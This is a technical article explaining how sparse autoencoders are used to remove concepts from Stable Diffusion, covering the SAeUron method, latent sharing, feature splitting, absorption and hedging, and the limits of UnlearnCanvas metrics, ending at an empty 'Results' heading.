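# Redundant features in sparse autoencoders and the training of concept-specific latents

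## How sparse autoencoders are used to remove a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a short list of active units, called latents. Researchers mostly use SAEs to study language models, but in *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used them to remove concepts from the image generator Stable Diffusion, a task also called unlearning. They trained SAEs on the generator, found the latents that become active when it draws an unwanted concept, such as an object or an artistic style, and turned those latents down while it was drawing. Retraining a generator on cleaned data takes too much computation to be practical, and most of the less demanding methods adjust the generator's weights, which makes it hard to tell afterwards what has changed. An SAE leaves the weights unchanged and can be removed at any time.

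Removing one concept can also degrade others. In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) used SAeUron to remove "Dogs in Cartoon style" and found that pictures of "Flowers in Cartoon style" also got worse. They attribute this to latents shared by both concepts. SAeUron uses a plain SAE, which is trained only to reconstruct the generator's activity, without concept labels, so nothing in its training makes it use separate latents for cartoon dogs and cartoon flowers.

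### Activations in a diffusion model

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise. It starts from an array of random numbers and runs the same neural network over it many times. Each pass, called a denoising step, estimates the remaining noise and removes some of it. Cywiński and Deja used 50 steps to collect training data for their SAEs and 100 steps in their tests. The object emerges gradually. Their simple classifier, which predicted the object from the SAE's latents alone, became more accurate as denoising went on.

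The denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image through a series of layers and then enlarges it again. The text prompt enters through cross-attention layers. For every location in the image, each of these layers computes a weight for each word of the prompt and mixes in information from the words in proportion to their weights. The weight on "dogs" tends to be large where a dog is forming.

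Each layer passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. After a cross-attention block, the activations form a feature map, which is a grid of $h \times w$ positions. Each position corresponds to one patch of the picture and holds a vector of $d$ numbers. SAeUron works on 16 × 16 grids with $d$ = 1,280, so one denoising step of one picture yields 256 vectors. The SAE processes each vector separately and is not given its position in the grid.

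The best block to train the SAE on depends on the concept being removed. Cywiński and Deja disabled the cross-attention blocks one at a time and compared the resulting images. Disabling up.1.2 removed the style almost entirely. Disabling the neighbouring block, up.1.1, damaged objects more than disabling any other block did, though the objects stayed visible. Cywiński and Deja therefore trained one SAE on up.1.2 for styles and another on up.1.1 for objects.

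### The autoencoder

Write $x$ for the activation vector of one patch. The encoder turns it into $n$ latent activations, the TopK rule discards most of them, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the rest:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{TopK}(z, k)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\hat{z} + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder subtracts the vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ to centre the input, and the decoder adds it back. $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ rows, one per latent, and $d$ columns, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one learned offset per latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the others to zero. $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $d$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Cywiński and Deja use $n$ = 20,480 latents, sixteen times the length of $x$, with $k$ = 32 for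 removing single styles or objects, as do Kim and colleagues. About one latent in 640 is therefore active for a given patch. During training, they apply TopK to a whole batch of $B$ vectors at once and keep the $B \times k$ largest activations, so a detailed patch can use more than 32 latents and a blank background fewer.

The decoder is easier to understand as a sum. If $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, then

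$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i \hat{z}_i\, d_i .$$

Each active latent adds a fixed vector, called its decoder direction, multiplied by the latent's activation. Training rescales every decoder direction to length one, so the size of a latent's contribution equals its activation.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

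The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second deals with a side effect of TopK. A latent that never ranks among the $k$ largest contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the first term gives it no signal to improve and it stays dead. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), whose recipe SAeUron follows, puts such latents to work on the leftovers. The main reconstruction misses an error $e = x - \hat{x}$. The most active of the dead latents, $k_{\text{aux}}$ in number, produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of that error through the same decoder, and the auxiliary loss is

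$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2 .$$

That gives the dead latents a gradient, the signal training uses to change weights, and so brings them back into use (*Cross-Layer TopK*, 2026). The coefficient $\alpha$ is usually 1/32, and a latent typically counts as dead after ten million training samples without activating.

Neither term of the training loss specifies which concept a latent should represent. Any assignment of latents to dogs, flowers and cartoons is as good as any other if it gives a close reconstruction. The reconstruction is also inexact. In SAeUron, the object SAE leaves 18.1% of the variance unexplained and the style SAE leaves 19.8%.

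### Turning latents down

To remove a concept, SAeUron inserts the trained SAE between the chosen block and the next one. The method selects latents for the concept using an importance score, which compares a latent's activity on the target concept with its activity on everything else. At every denoising step, the SAE encodes each patch vector, the method multiplies the selected latents' activations by a negative number called the suppression multiplier, the decoder turns the result back into a vector, and denoising continues.

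The sum form of the decoder makes the effect on a patch easy to write down. Let $F_c$ be the set of latents selected for concept $c$, and let suppression change their activations from $\hat{z}_i$ to $\hat{z}'_i$. The patch vector becomes

$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in F_c} (\hat{z}'_i - \hat{z}_i)\, d_i .$$

Cywiński and Deja add back the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Otherwise every patch would lose that part, including patches unrelated to the target. Setting $\hat{z}'_i$ to zero would only remove the latent's contribution, while a negative multiplier also pushes the vector in the opposite direction along $d_i$.

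The concept appears in the formula only through the choice of $F_c$. Whenever a selected latent is active strongly enough to trigger suppression, the patch moves along $d_i$, whether the patch belongs to a cat, a dog or a sofa. The precision of the removal therefore depends on which latents the SAE learned.

### Latent sharing and feature splitting

Latent sharing occurs when one SAE latent is active for several concepts. Suppressing that latent to remove one concept also damages the others. For example, a latent that is active on fur may score well for cats, but suppressing it to remove cats would also remove the fur from dogs.

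If the same SAE has one latent for cats' faces and another for their bodies, suppressing only the face latent leaves a body that most viewers would still take for a cat's. The target concept survives in this case because of feature splitting, where one concept is spread over several latents.

When an SAE splits a concept across several latents, suppressing more of them removes more of the concept but also raises the risk of suppressing a latent that another concept needs. If the SAE also shares latents between concepts, the user must choose between leaving traces of the target and damaging neighbouring concepts. SAeUron already suppresses an average of 1.9 latents per object, compared with one per style.

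Papers tend to call both faults "redundancy". Kim and colleagues write of redundant selection when the same latents are selected for different concepts, and of reducing redundancy when the information about a concept fits into fewer latents. *SAEmnesia* (2025) aims to prevent feature splitting by training an SAE with concept labels so that each concept gets its own latent. A method can fix one fault without fixing the other, so it helps to check which one a paper addresses.

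### Measuring a removal

Most work on SAE-based removal reports results on one benchmark, *UnlearnCanvas*. To build it, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, such as cats and waterfalls, and used a commercial photo editor to render every photograph in 60 artistic styles. They evaluate 50 of the styles and hold out the other ten. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the images so that it reliably follows the prompt "An image of {object} in {style} style" for any pair. To evaluate the generated images, they trained classifiers to identify the object and style in a picture.

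The artificial styles make it easier to measure the effect of removing a style, because a classifier can recognise them reliably. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same approach with WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, their classifier recognised the style in only 56.7% of the pictures that a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.0 produced, compared with 98% on UnlearnCanvas. With so many errors before any removal, the WikiArt classifier would be of little use for measuring what a removal did.

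Suppose somebody removes cats and then generates one picture for each of the 1,000 prompts, which cover every object in every style. Cywiński and Deja average their results over five random seeds. The benchmark's three accuracy scores would be as follows.

Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of the 50 cat prompts whose pictures the object classifier does *not* label as cats. If 46 of the pictures get some other label, UA is 92%, and the four still labeled as cats could be a sign of feature splitting.

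In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of the other 950 prompts for which the classifier finds the right object. If it misses all 50 dogs but recognises everything else, IRA is 900 out of 950, or 94.7%.

Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) uses the style classifier instead, to check whether pictures still have the style named in the prompt. If the classifier identifies the right style in 900 of 1,000 pictures, CRA is 90%. When the target is a style, the two classifiers swap roles.

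In this example, the removal destroys the dogs completely, but IRA falls by only about five points because it is an average over 19 objects. Latent sharing should do most of its harm to concepts closely related to the target, and the average hides that harm. Zhang and colleagues publish heatmaps with a separate cell for each pair of removed and tested concepts, which show this kind of damage better than the headline scores.

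UA alone can mislead because a method that removes the target may also damage much of the rest. UCE, which rewrites the generator's cross-attention weights with a closed-form formula, reaches a UA of 94.31% when it removes objects, but its IRA is 39.35% and its CRA is 34.67%. SalUn, which fine-tunes only the weights that matter most for the target, has a lower UA of 86.91%, but its IRA is 96.35% and its CRA is 99.59%.

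### What the classifiers miss

The object classifier assigns one of 20 labels to every picture, whatever the picture contains. Cywiński and Deja point out that SAeUron often removes an object without replacing it, which makes the classifier's answer largely random. If the answer were uniformly random, one picture in twenty would still be labelled "cats", so a perfect removal of cats would score a UA of about 95%.

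In practice the classifier's guesses can also heavily favor certain classes. Zhang and colleagues examined ESD, a method that fine-tunes the generator to steer away from the target, and found that its pictures often had no identifiable object, just textures resembling waves and foliage. The classifier mostly labeled these "Sea" or "Trees". Such pictures count as a success when the target is cats but often as a failure when the target is the sea, and ESD's UA on the sea is low.

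UA also doesn't measure whether an altered generator draws what it would have drawn if it had never learned the style. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compares altered generators with others whose training never included the target style. When prompted for a Monet, the generators that had never learned the style produced broad mixtures of red and blue watercolour, while ESD and EDiff, two methods that do well on UA, produced pictures with hardly any style. Such neutral pictures are acceptable if the goal is only to remove the style, but not if the generator is meant to behave as if it had never seen it.

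The most serious omission, at least for SAE methods, is visual damage. A smeared or half-grey picture of a cat raises UA as much as a clean picture of an empty room does. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) measured how often such damage occurs. They used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to flag pictures with faults such as a large grey, white or black blob that doesn't match its surroundings. The model flagged 1% to 2% of pictures made without any removal. It flagged 57% when SAeUron was used to remove the objects of UnlearnCanvas, and between 43.1% and 61% for the other three SAE methods in the comparison.

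Cassano and colleagues checked the automatic judge of image quality by having 18 people review a sample of 150 images. By majority vote, the people found damage in none of the untouched images and in 90.7% of the images from SAEmnesia. The automatic judge had flagged 10% and 39.5%, respectively. On this sample, it greatly understated the damage from SAE-based removal. SAEmnesia's UA for objects is 94.65%.

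UnlearnCanvas includes one measure of image quality, FID, which compares the overall statistics of a set of generated images with those of a reference set. SAeUron's FID of 61.43 is the fourth best of the ten methods that Cywiński and Deja compare, even though more than half of the pictures with a removed object have visible faults.

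## Why training for sparse reconstruction mixes concepts

The pressure for sparsity makes a plain SAE more likely to mix concepts than it would be by chance. When two concepts have something in common, blending features that the generator keeps separate can let the SAE use one fewer active latent, which training rewards.

### A case with two animals

Suppose the generator represents three features as orthogonal unit vectors: $a$ for being an animal, $c$ for what distinguishes cats and $d$ for what distinguishes dogs. A patch of cat has the activation $a + c$, and a patch of dog has $a + d$. At least two dictionaries, or sets of decoder directions, can reconstruct both activations.

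The parts dictionary has one latent per feature, with the directions $a$, $c$ and $d$. The merged dictionary has one latent per animal:

$$m_{\text{cat}} = \frac{a + c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad m_{\text{dog}} = \frac{a + d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives each direction length one. A cat's activation is then

$$a + c \;=\; 1 \cdot a + 1 \cdot c \;=\; \sqrt{2}\; m_{\text{cat}},$$

so the parts dictionary needs two active latents and the merged one needs only one. Both reconstruct the cat perfectly. Many SAEs enforce sparsity with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the latent activations, times a constant, to the training loss. That sum is 2 for the parts dictionary and 1.41 for the merged one, so the merged dictionary has the lower loss.

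SAeUron's SAEs have no such penalty, but TopK has a similar effect. With $k$ = 1, the parts dictionary can keep only one of $a$ and $c$, so it loses half of the cat's squared length, while the merged dictionary loses nothing. With $k$ = 32 the limit is looser, but a real patch contains many more than two features. Any latent not needed for the cat can reconstruct something else, such as the background, so merging still lowers the error.

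In the parts dictionary, the latent for $a$ is active on both cats and dogs, which is latent sharing. Suppressing both $a$ and $c$ to remove cats also removes the animal part from every dog. Suppressing only $c$ leaves the dogs unchanged, but it also leaves $a$ in the cats, and a generic animal may still be mistaken for a cat.

The merged dictionary has no latent for $a$, but its two directions overlap. Their cosine is 0.5, where 0 would mean a right angle and 1 the same direction. Suppose the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, with no offsets, and $k$ = 2. On a dog, the dog latent has an activation of 1.41 and the cat latent has

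$$(a + d) \cdot m_{\text{cat}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71 .$$

TopK keeps both. Setting the cat latent to zero changes the dog to

$$a + d - 0.71\, m_{\text{cat}} = \tfrac{1}{2}a - \tfrac{1}{2}c + d .$$

The dog has lost half of its animal part. A suppression multiplier of −1 doubles the change and leaves $d - c$, which has no animal part.

This leak is avoidable. TopK with $k$ = 1 would discard the weaker activation, and so would an activation threshold between 0.71 and 1.41. Training can also find an encoder direction that differs from the decoder direction. If the cat latent's encoder direction is $\sqrt{2}\,c$, its activation is 1.41 on cats and zero on dogs. Its decoder direction still contains $a$, though, so where a cat and a dog overlap in one patch, removing the cat also removes the animal part of the dog. Neither dictionary isolates "cat" completely, because being an animal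 is part of being a cat.

The same thing happens with other combinations of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each pair, and describe the blue square with one. Similarly, 20 objects in 50 styles need 70 latents if the SAE keeps objects and styles separate and 1,000 if it has one for every pair. SAeUron's SAEs have 20,480 latents, which is enough for either. SAeUron can usually remove a style with a single latent, which suggests that its SAE hasn't divided the styles up by object.

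Kim and colleagues found that different concepts overlap substantially in the latents of SAeUron's SAE, but most of the evidence on how this mixing arises comes from language models.

### Splitting and absorption

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues named feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained SAEs of several widths (numbers of latents) on a one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The SAE with 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 had many more. The splits did not form a clean tree, because latents at one width could both split and merge at the next.

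Splitting does limited harm as long as the pieces are easy to recognise. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a form of splitting whose pieces are hard to recognise. They studied how SAEs represent the first letter of a word, using the language model Gemma-2-2B and a public collection of SAEs trained on it. For comparison with the latents, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the first letter from the model's activations.

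One SAE had a latent that was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A latent for variants of "short" was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the first latent's cosine. But its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting this latent to zero lowered the model's score for the correct first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's decoder direction, the effect disappeared.

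They call this feature absorption. A specific latent takes over the direction of a more general one, and the general latent then stays inactive where it should be active. This occurs when one feature appears only with another, as "short" appears only with "starts with S". They prove that absorption reduces the L1 penalty. Their argument also applies to the two animals, since $c$ appears only with $a$, while $a$ also appears without $c$.

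Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The animal latent has the encoder direction $a - \delta c$ and the decoder direction $a$. The cat latent has the encoder direction $c$ and the decoder direction $c + \delta a$. On a cat, their activations are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1 - \delta)\,a + (c + \delta a) = a + c .$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, but the sum of the activations is $2 - \delta$, so the penalty pushes $\delta$ towards 1. At $\delta$ = 1 the animal latent is inactive on cats and the cat latent supplies both features. The proof lets the cat latent's decoder direction grow longer as $\delta$ rises. If training fixes that length at one, as SAeUron's does, the sum still falls, from 2 to 1.41.

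Chanin and colleagues checked this with artificial data built from four features, using an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latents for those two showed absorption and the other two stayed correct. An SAE that applied TopK to whole batches, with $k$ = 2 and no L1 penalty, also showed absorption on a larger artificial set. Absorption does not require a strict hierarchy. In another test, the more specific feature occurred on its own 5% of the time, and the general latent still activated at only 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when its own feature was alone.

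Absorption hides part of a concept from somebody trying to remove it. Suppressing the general animal latent would damage the model's representation of dogs but not of the absorbed cats. In the first-letter experiments, Chanin and colleagues zeroed the latent for a word's real first letter and activated the latent for a different letter. Some words switched completely to the new letter, while others didn't change. Absorption would produce this pattern, though the experiment doesn't establish that it was the cause.

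### Hedging in narrow autoencoders

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. An SAE with too few latents mixes the features in a different way. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) first trained an SAE with one latent on data made from two features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the latent's direction matched the more frequent one. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the latent's direction also included some of the second, about a quarter as much as of the first.

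Training for sparse reconstruction mixes concepts because a mixed latent can lower the reconstruction loss. Suppose 30% of inputs contain only the general feature, 10% contain both the general and the specific feature, and the rest contain neither. A latent that points exactly along the general feature reconstructs the 30% perfectly but misses the specific feature in the 10%, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards the specific feature makes reconstruction slightly worse on the common inputs and much better on the rare ones, and the average error falls to 0.07. Bricken and colleagues had expected a squared-error loss to avoid this mixing.

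A higher L1 penalty doesn't change the result here, because the specific feature never occurs alone and adding it to the latent doesn't make the latent active more often. But a higher penalty helped when the features were loosely correlated and could each occur alone.

Features that tend not to occur together also cause hedging. The latent then picks up a negative amount of the other feature, and a higher penalty doesn't change this. This could matter on UnlearnCanvas, where each prompt asks for a single object, so cats and dogs rarely share a picture. If a cat latent contains a small negative amount of dog, pushing the activation away from cats also pushes it slightly towards dogs. This mixing follows from the loss whenever the SAE is too narrow. It's hard to say whether 20,480 latents are too few for Stable Diffusion, because the number of features it represents is unknown.

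In the artificial data, adding a second latent eliminated the hedging of features that were merely correlated, and the SAE recovered both features perfectly. To see whether the same holds in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it further, alongside a copy with nothing added. If an old latent had been hedging, the new latents should take over the features it had wrongly mixed in, and the old latent's decoder direction should move accordingly. They measured this movement along the new latents' directions and subtracted the movement along random directions.

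They ran this test on SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with widths from 128 to 65,536. Hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below, and it fell as the SAEs got wider but never reached zero. It also appeared to be worse with batch-wise TopK, which SAeUron uses, than with an L1 penalty. When they added one latent in a separate test, it activated on code that loads style sheets into web pages. The old latent that changed most was for an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets, so the two were closely related, as the explanation predicts.

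### Latents that break into other latents

If hedging comes from having too few latents, a much wider SAE might find the right ones. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with unlimited latents would find an ideal set of features, and that narrower SAEs give coarser summaries of that set. Leask and colleagues tested this idea on eight SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and found two problems.

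Small SAEs miss some of the information that larger SAEs capture. Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. It tended to improve when the inserted latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Inserting latents that did have a close counterpart tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice.

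Large SAEs learn combinations of concepts. Some of their latents resembled several latents in a smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To find out what such latents consist of, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, astronomy and Germany, among other concepts.

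Leask and colleagues then gave a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-SAE explains only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may contain more than the few parts it finds. But those parts are enough to show that many latents in a large SAE aren't basic units. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of indivisible features.

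### What width and *k* change

Widening an SAE reduces hedging and lets it learn features that a narrower one misses, but also gives it more room to split concepts and learn combinations. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al.) compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and found more absorption in the wider ones. Matryoshka SAEs, which require small groups of latents to reconstruct the input on their own, by contrast have less absorption but more hedging.

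Lowering $k$ increases the pressure to merge. In the first-letter experiments, sparser SAEs had more splitting and absorption. Their best latent for a letter rarely responded to words that start with another letter, but it missed many that start with the right one. With more latents active per word, the best latent missed fewer words but responded to more wrong ones. So raising $k$ makes it less likely that part of a concept is hidden in another latent, but allows weak activations like the 0.71 on the dog. The best number of active latents also varied between letters. Rare letters such as Z did best with the fewest, while others did best with 30 to 50. An SAE that must represent 20 objects has to use the same $k$ for all of them.

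Hedging depends much less on sparsity than on width. *Feature Hedging* varied the average number of active latents from about 5 to 200 and found only a minor effect.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) makes a similar general argument about width. An SAE with fewer latents than concepts must leave some concepts out or make some latents cover more than one. If it has more latents than concepts, it must leave some unused or represent a concept several times. Even equal numbers wouldn't guarantee that each concept gets its own latent, since the merged dictionary for cats and dogs has two latents for two animals.

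Their measurements also raise doubts about whether greater sparsity gives finer latents. For each input, they computed each latent's share of the total activation. Sparser SAEs for GPT-2 Small concentrated more of the activation in a few dominant latents in 17 of 18 combinations of width and design. Those dominant latents were harder to interpret and more often had near-duplicates among the decoder directions. Zhang and Wang leave open whether sparsity breaks activations into finer units or mostly silences the minor latents. If it mostly silences them, lowering $k$ would shorten the list of active latents without making any of them more specific to a concept.

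### When sharing is correct

Latent sharing, which has looked like a defect so far, can be a sign that the SAE has described the generator correctly. In the animal case, the parts dictionary is the accurate one. It contains exactly the three features that the generator represents, and it has a shared latent because cats and dogs share the feature $a$. An SAE that gave cats a latent of their own, containing everything about them, would be using the merged dictionary, which hides that the generator uses $a$ for both animals.

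It also isn't obvious what counts as one concept. Zhang and Wang treat one concept per latent as an ideal to check against a list of concepts at a chosen level of detail. UnlearnCanvas has a label for cats, but it could have had one for mammals or one for each breed without any change to the generator. Chanin and colleagues similarly say that, depending on the purpose, an SAE with separate latents for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lowercase l may be more useful than one with a single latent for both.

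Someone who wants to remove the concept of cats has already chosen a level of detail, and a less faithful latent can suit that purpose better. For example, the "short" latent makes the SAE's account of "starts with S" wrong, because the general latent no longer covers every such word. But it would let someone interfere with the spelling of "short" without affecting other S words. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task, and unlearning is one of the tasks they list. Training an SAE with concept labels tailors it to the task even further. Better removal can justify this training whether or not the resulting latents are the generator's own features.

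The possible gain depends on whether the generator has a feature like $c$. If it does, and that feature carries most of what makes a cat recognisable, a faithful SAE already allows a clean removal as long as the user doesn't select $a$. If cats differ from other things only in their combination of fur, whiskers and pointed ears, each of which the generator also uses elsewhere, no faithful latent will be active on cats alone. A latent for cats would have to merge these features, and plain sparse training may or may not produce one.

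## SAeUron: finding a concept's latents after training

SAeUron first trains a plain SAE, then looks for a concept's latents. Cywiński and Deja use concept labels only in the second stage, to find which latents are more active on, for example, cats than on other things. *SAEmnesia* starts from this design and measures its gains against it, as do Kim and colleagues.

### Training data and the importance score

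The training data for the object SAE (block up.1.1) and the style SAE (up.1.2) come from images that Stable Diffusion generates from one-sentence prompts, such as "A cat wearing a superhero cape leaping between buildings". Style prompts end with a phrase like "in Cartoon style". *SAEmnesia*, which follows the same procedure, uses 80 of these prompts for each object. Training the object SAE took about 28 hours on one graphics card, and training the style SAE took about 59.

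Cywiński and Deja then run a labelled set of activations through the trained SAE. For styles, the set comes from 20 prompts, one per object, repeated in every style. For objects, it comes from the one-sentence prompts with no style attached. Let $D_c$ be the activations from pictures of concept $c$ and $D_{\neg c}$ the activations from all the other pictures. Let $\mu(i,t,D)$ be the average activation of latent $i$ at denoising step $t$ over a set $D$. The importance score is

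$$\text{score}(i,t,c) = \frac{\mu(i,t,D_c)}{\sum_j \mu(j,t,D_c) + \delta} \;-\; \frac{\mu(i,t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu(j,t,D_{\neg c}) + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first fraction is the latent's share of all activity on the target, and the second is its share of all activity on everything else. A latent that supplies 5% of the activity on cats and 1% elsewhere scores 0.04. One that is equally prominent everywhere scores zero, however active it is.

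SAeUron suppresses the $\tau_c$ latents with the highest scores. It computes the scores separately for each denoising step, so the selected latents can change between steps. Most latents score close to zero for any concept, and more latents score highly early in denoising than late.

Before selecting latents, SAeUron also discards dead ones and those whose activation frequency is above the 99th percentile (about 200 of the 20,480). The frequency cutoff guards against latents that are active on almost any picture. It rarely removes a latent that two or three concepts share, because such a latent is inactive most of the time.

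### A worked example

In a simple example, 20 objects are equally common, and each activates two latents at strength 1. Cats activate a cat latent and an animal latent, while dogs activate a dog latent and the same animal latent. Each of the other 18 objects activates two latents that no other object activates.

On cats, the total activity is 2, so the cat latent and the animal latent each have a share of 0.5. On the other 19 objects, the cat latent is never active. The animal latent is active on one of the 19, so its average activation is 1/19. Total activity is still 2, which makes its share 1/38. The scores for cats are therefore

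$$\text{cat latent: } \; 0.5 - 0 = 0.5, \qquad \text{animal latent: } \; 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{38} \approx 0.47 .$$

Every other latent scores below zero. Suppressing the top two latents to remove cats also suppresses the animal latent, which damages every dog. Suppressing only the top latent avoids this damage but may leave a generic animal where the cat was.

The animal latent scores high because the second fraction is an average over all 19 other objects. The latent supplies half of the activity on dogs but none on the other 18, so the average is under 3%. If bears, rabbits and horses shared the latent too, it would still score 0.39. Adding unrelated objects to the data makes the problem worse. With 100 objects instead of 20, a latent shared only by cats and dogs would score 0.495, almost the same as the cat latent. Its score would be zero if SAeUron subtracted the latent's largest share on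 any other object instead of the average.

The score can even rank a strong latent that is active on two animals above a weaker one that is active only on cats. Suppose the animal latent is active at strength 2 and everything else stays the same. Its share of the activity on cats rises to two thirds and its score is 0.62, while the cat latent's score drops to 0.33.

Real scores are much lower than these. *SAEmnesia* reports that the highest score of any latent for flowers in SAeUron's SAE is 0.0166 and takes this as a sign of feature splitting. Latent sharing could also contribute, since a latent that is prominent on flowers and on many other objects also scores low, so the score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two faults.

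### The suppression rule

At each step, SAeUron changes a selected latent's activation on a patch only if it exceeds the latent's average over the whole labelled set $D$:

$$\hat{z}'_i = \begin{cases} \gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)\,\hat{z}_i & \text{if } \hat{z}_i > \mu(i,t,D) \\ \hat{z}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the suppression multiplier. The rule multiplies a latent's activation by $\gamma_c$ times the latent's average activation on the target, rather than by $\gamma_c$ alone. Suppose a latent is active at strength 2 on a quarter of the patches in cat pictures and inactive on the rest. Its average is 0.5, so a $\gamma_c$ of −15 multiplies its activation by −7.5, which changes 2 to −15.

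Cywiński and Deja use a multiplier of −1 for every style and between −5 and −30 for objects. The averaging may partly explain why objects need larger multipliers. An object covers only some patches, while a style covers most of the picture, so the object's latents have lower averages.

The threshold keeps SAeUron from reacting to faint activations, but it does little to keep it from reacting to dogs. In the worked example with both latents at strength 1, the animal latent is active on two objects out of 20, so its average over all the data is 0.1. Its activation on a dog is 1, ten times the threshold. The merged cat latent from the two-animal case activates at 1.41 on cats and 0.71 on dogs. If it were inactive on the other 18 objects, its threshold would be only about 0.11, well below its activation on dogs.

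Papers differ on what happens after decoding. Kim and colleagues describe SAeUron as decoding the modified latents and say nothing about the reconstruction error. Cywiński and Deja's own text keeps the error term. Their pseudocode is confusing on this point, because its last line adds the difference between two lists of latent activations. Such a list has 20,480 entries and the activation vector has 1,280, so the sum can't be formed as written. The line makes sense only if it is meant to add $x - \hat{x}$, which agrees with the text:

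$$x' = \hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x})$$

where $\hat{x}'$ is the reconstruction from the modified latents.

Because the reconstruction error is added back, the SAE does not change a patch on which no selected latent passes the threshold. However, any trace of the cat that the SAE failed to reconstruct also remains.

### How many latents an object takes

For styles, Cywiński and Deja suppress one latent at each step. They also increased the activation of a style's top latents while generating from an empty prompt, and the pictures took on that style. This is good evidence that the latents have a causal effect on how the style is drawn.

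The number of latents varies much more for objects. Cywiński and Deja use a validation set to tune both this number and the multiplier separately for each object. Cats take one latent, dogs and fishes two, butterflies three, horses 25, and trees and waterfalls 30. The average over the 20 objects is about 15. The figure of 1.9 latents per object given earlier fits a test in which they classified objects from their latents, and it understates how many latents they use to remove an object.

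In the tuning results for cats, dogs and towers, SAeUron needed a negative multiplier to remove the object reliably. When Cywiński and Deja set the selected latents to zero, UA stayed between 1.3% and 8.7%, whether they selected one latent or 30. With 30 latents and a multiplier of −20, UA reached 97.0%. With a single latent, it never exceeded 63.3%, even with the stronger multipliers. So setting the selected latents to zero barely affects the object. The generator can still produce the object from the other latents, the reconstruction error or the blocks that the SAE doesn't touch. SAeUron works by pushing the activation strongly in the opposite direction, which is also a likely cause of the visual faults that Cassano and colleagues found.

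The classification test supports the same conclusion. Stable Diffusion runs its network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the two estimates. Cywiński and Deja used activations from the run without the prompt, so that the words couldn't reveal the object. They then tried to identify the object with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns a picture to the class of the most similar known examples. The classifier was highly accurate at most steps when it used two high-scoring latents per object, 40 in all. With 40 latents picked at random, its accuracy was lower but still far above the 5% expected from guessing.

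Cywiński and Deja take the result for random latents as proof that the SAE learns meaningful visual features. The result is less encouraging for removal. If 40 random latents out of 20,480 carry usable information about the object, that information is spread widely, and suppressing a few top-scoring latents will leave much of it in place. Some of the information could be indirect, though. For example, a classifier can use a latent for blue water to identify the sea or jellyfish, even though the latent isn't needed to draw either.

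### Results on styles and objects

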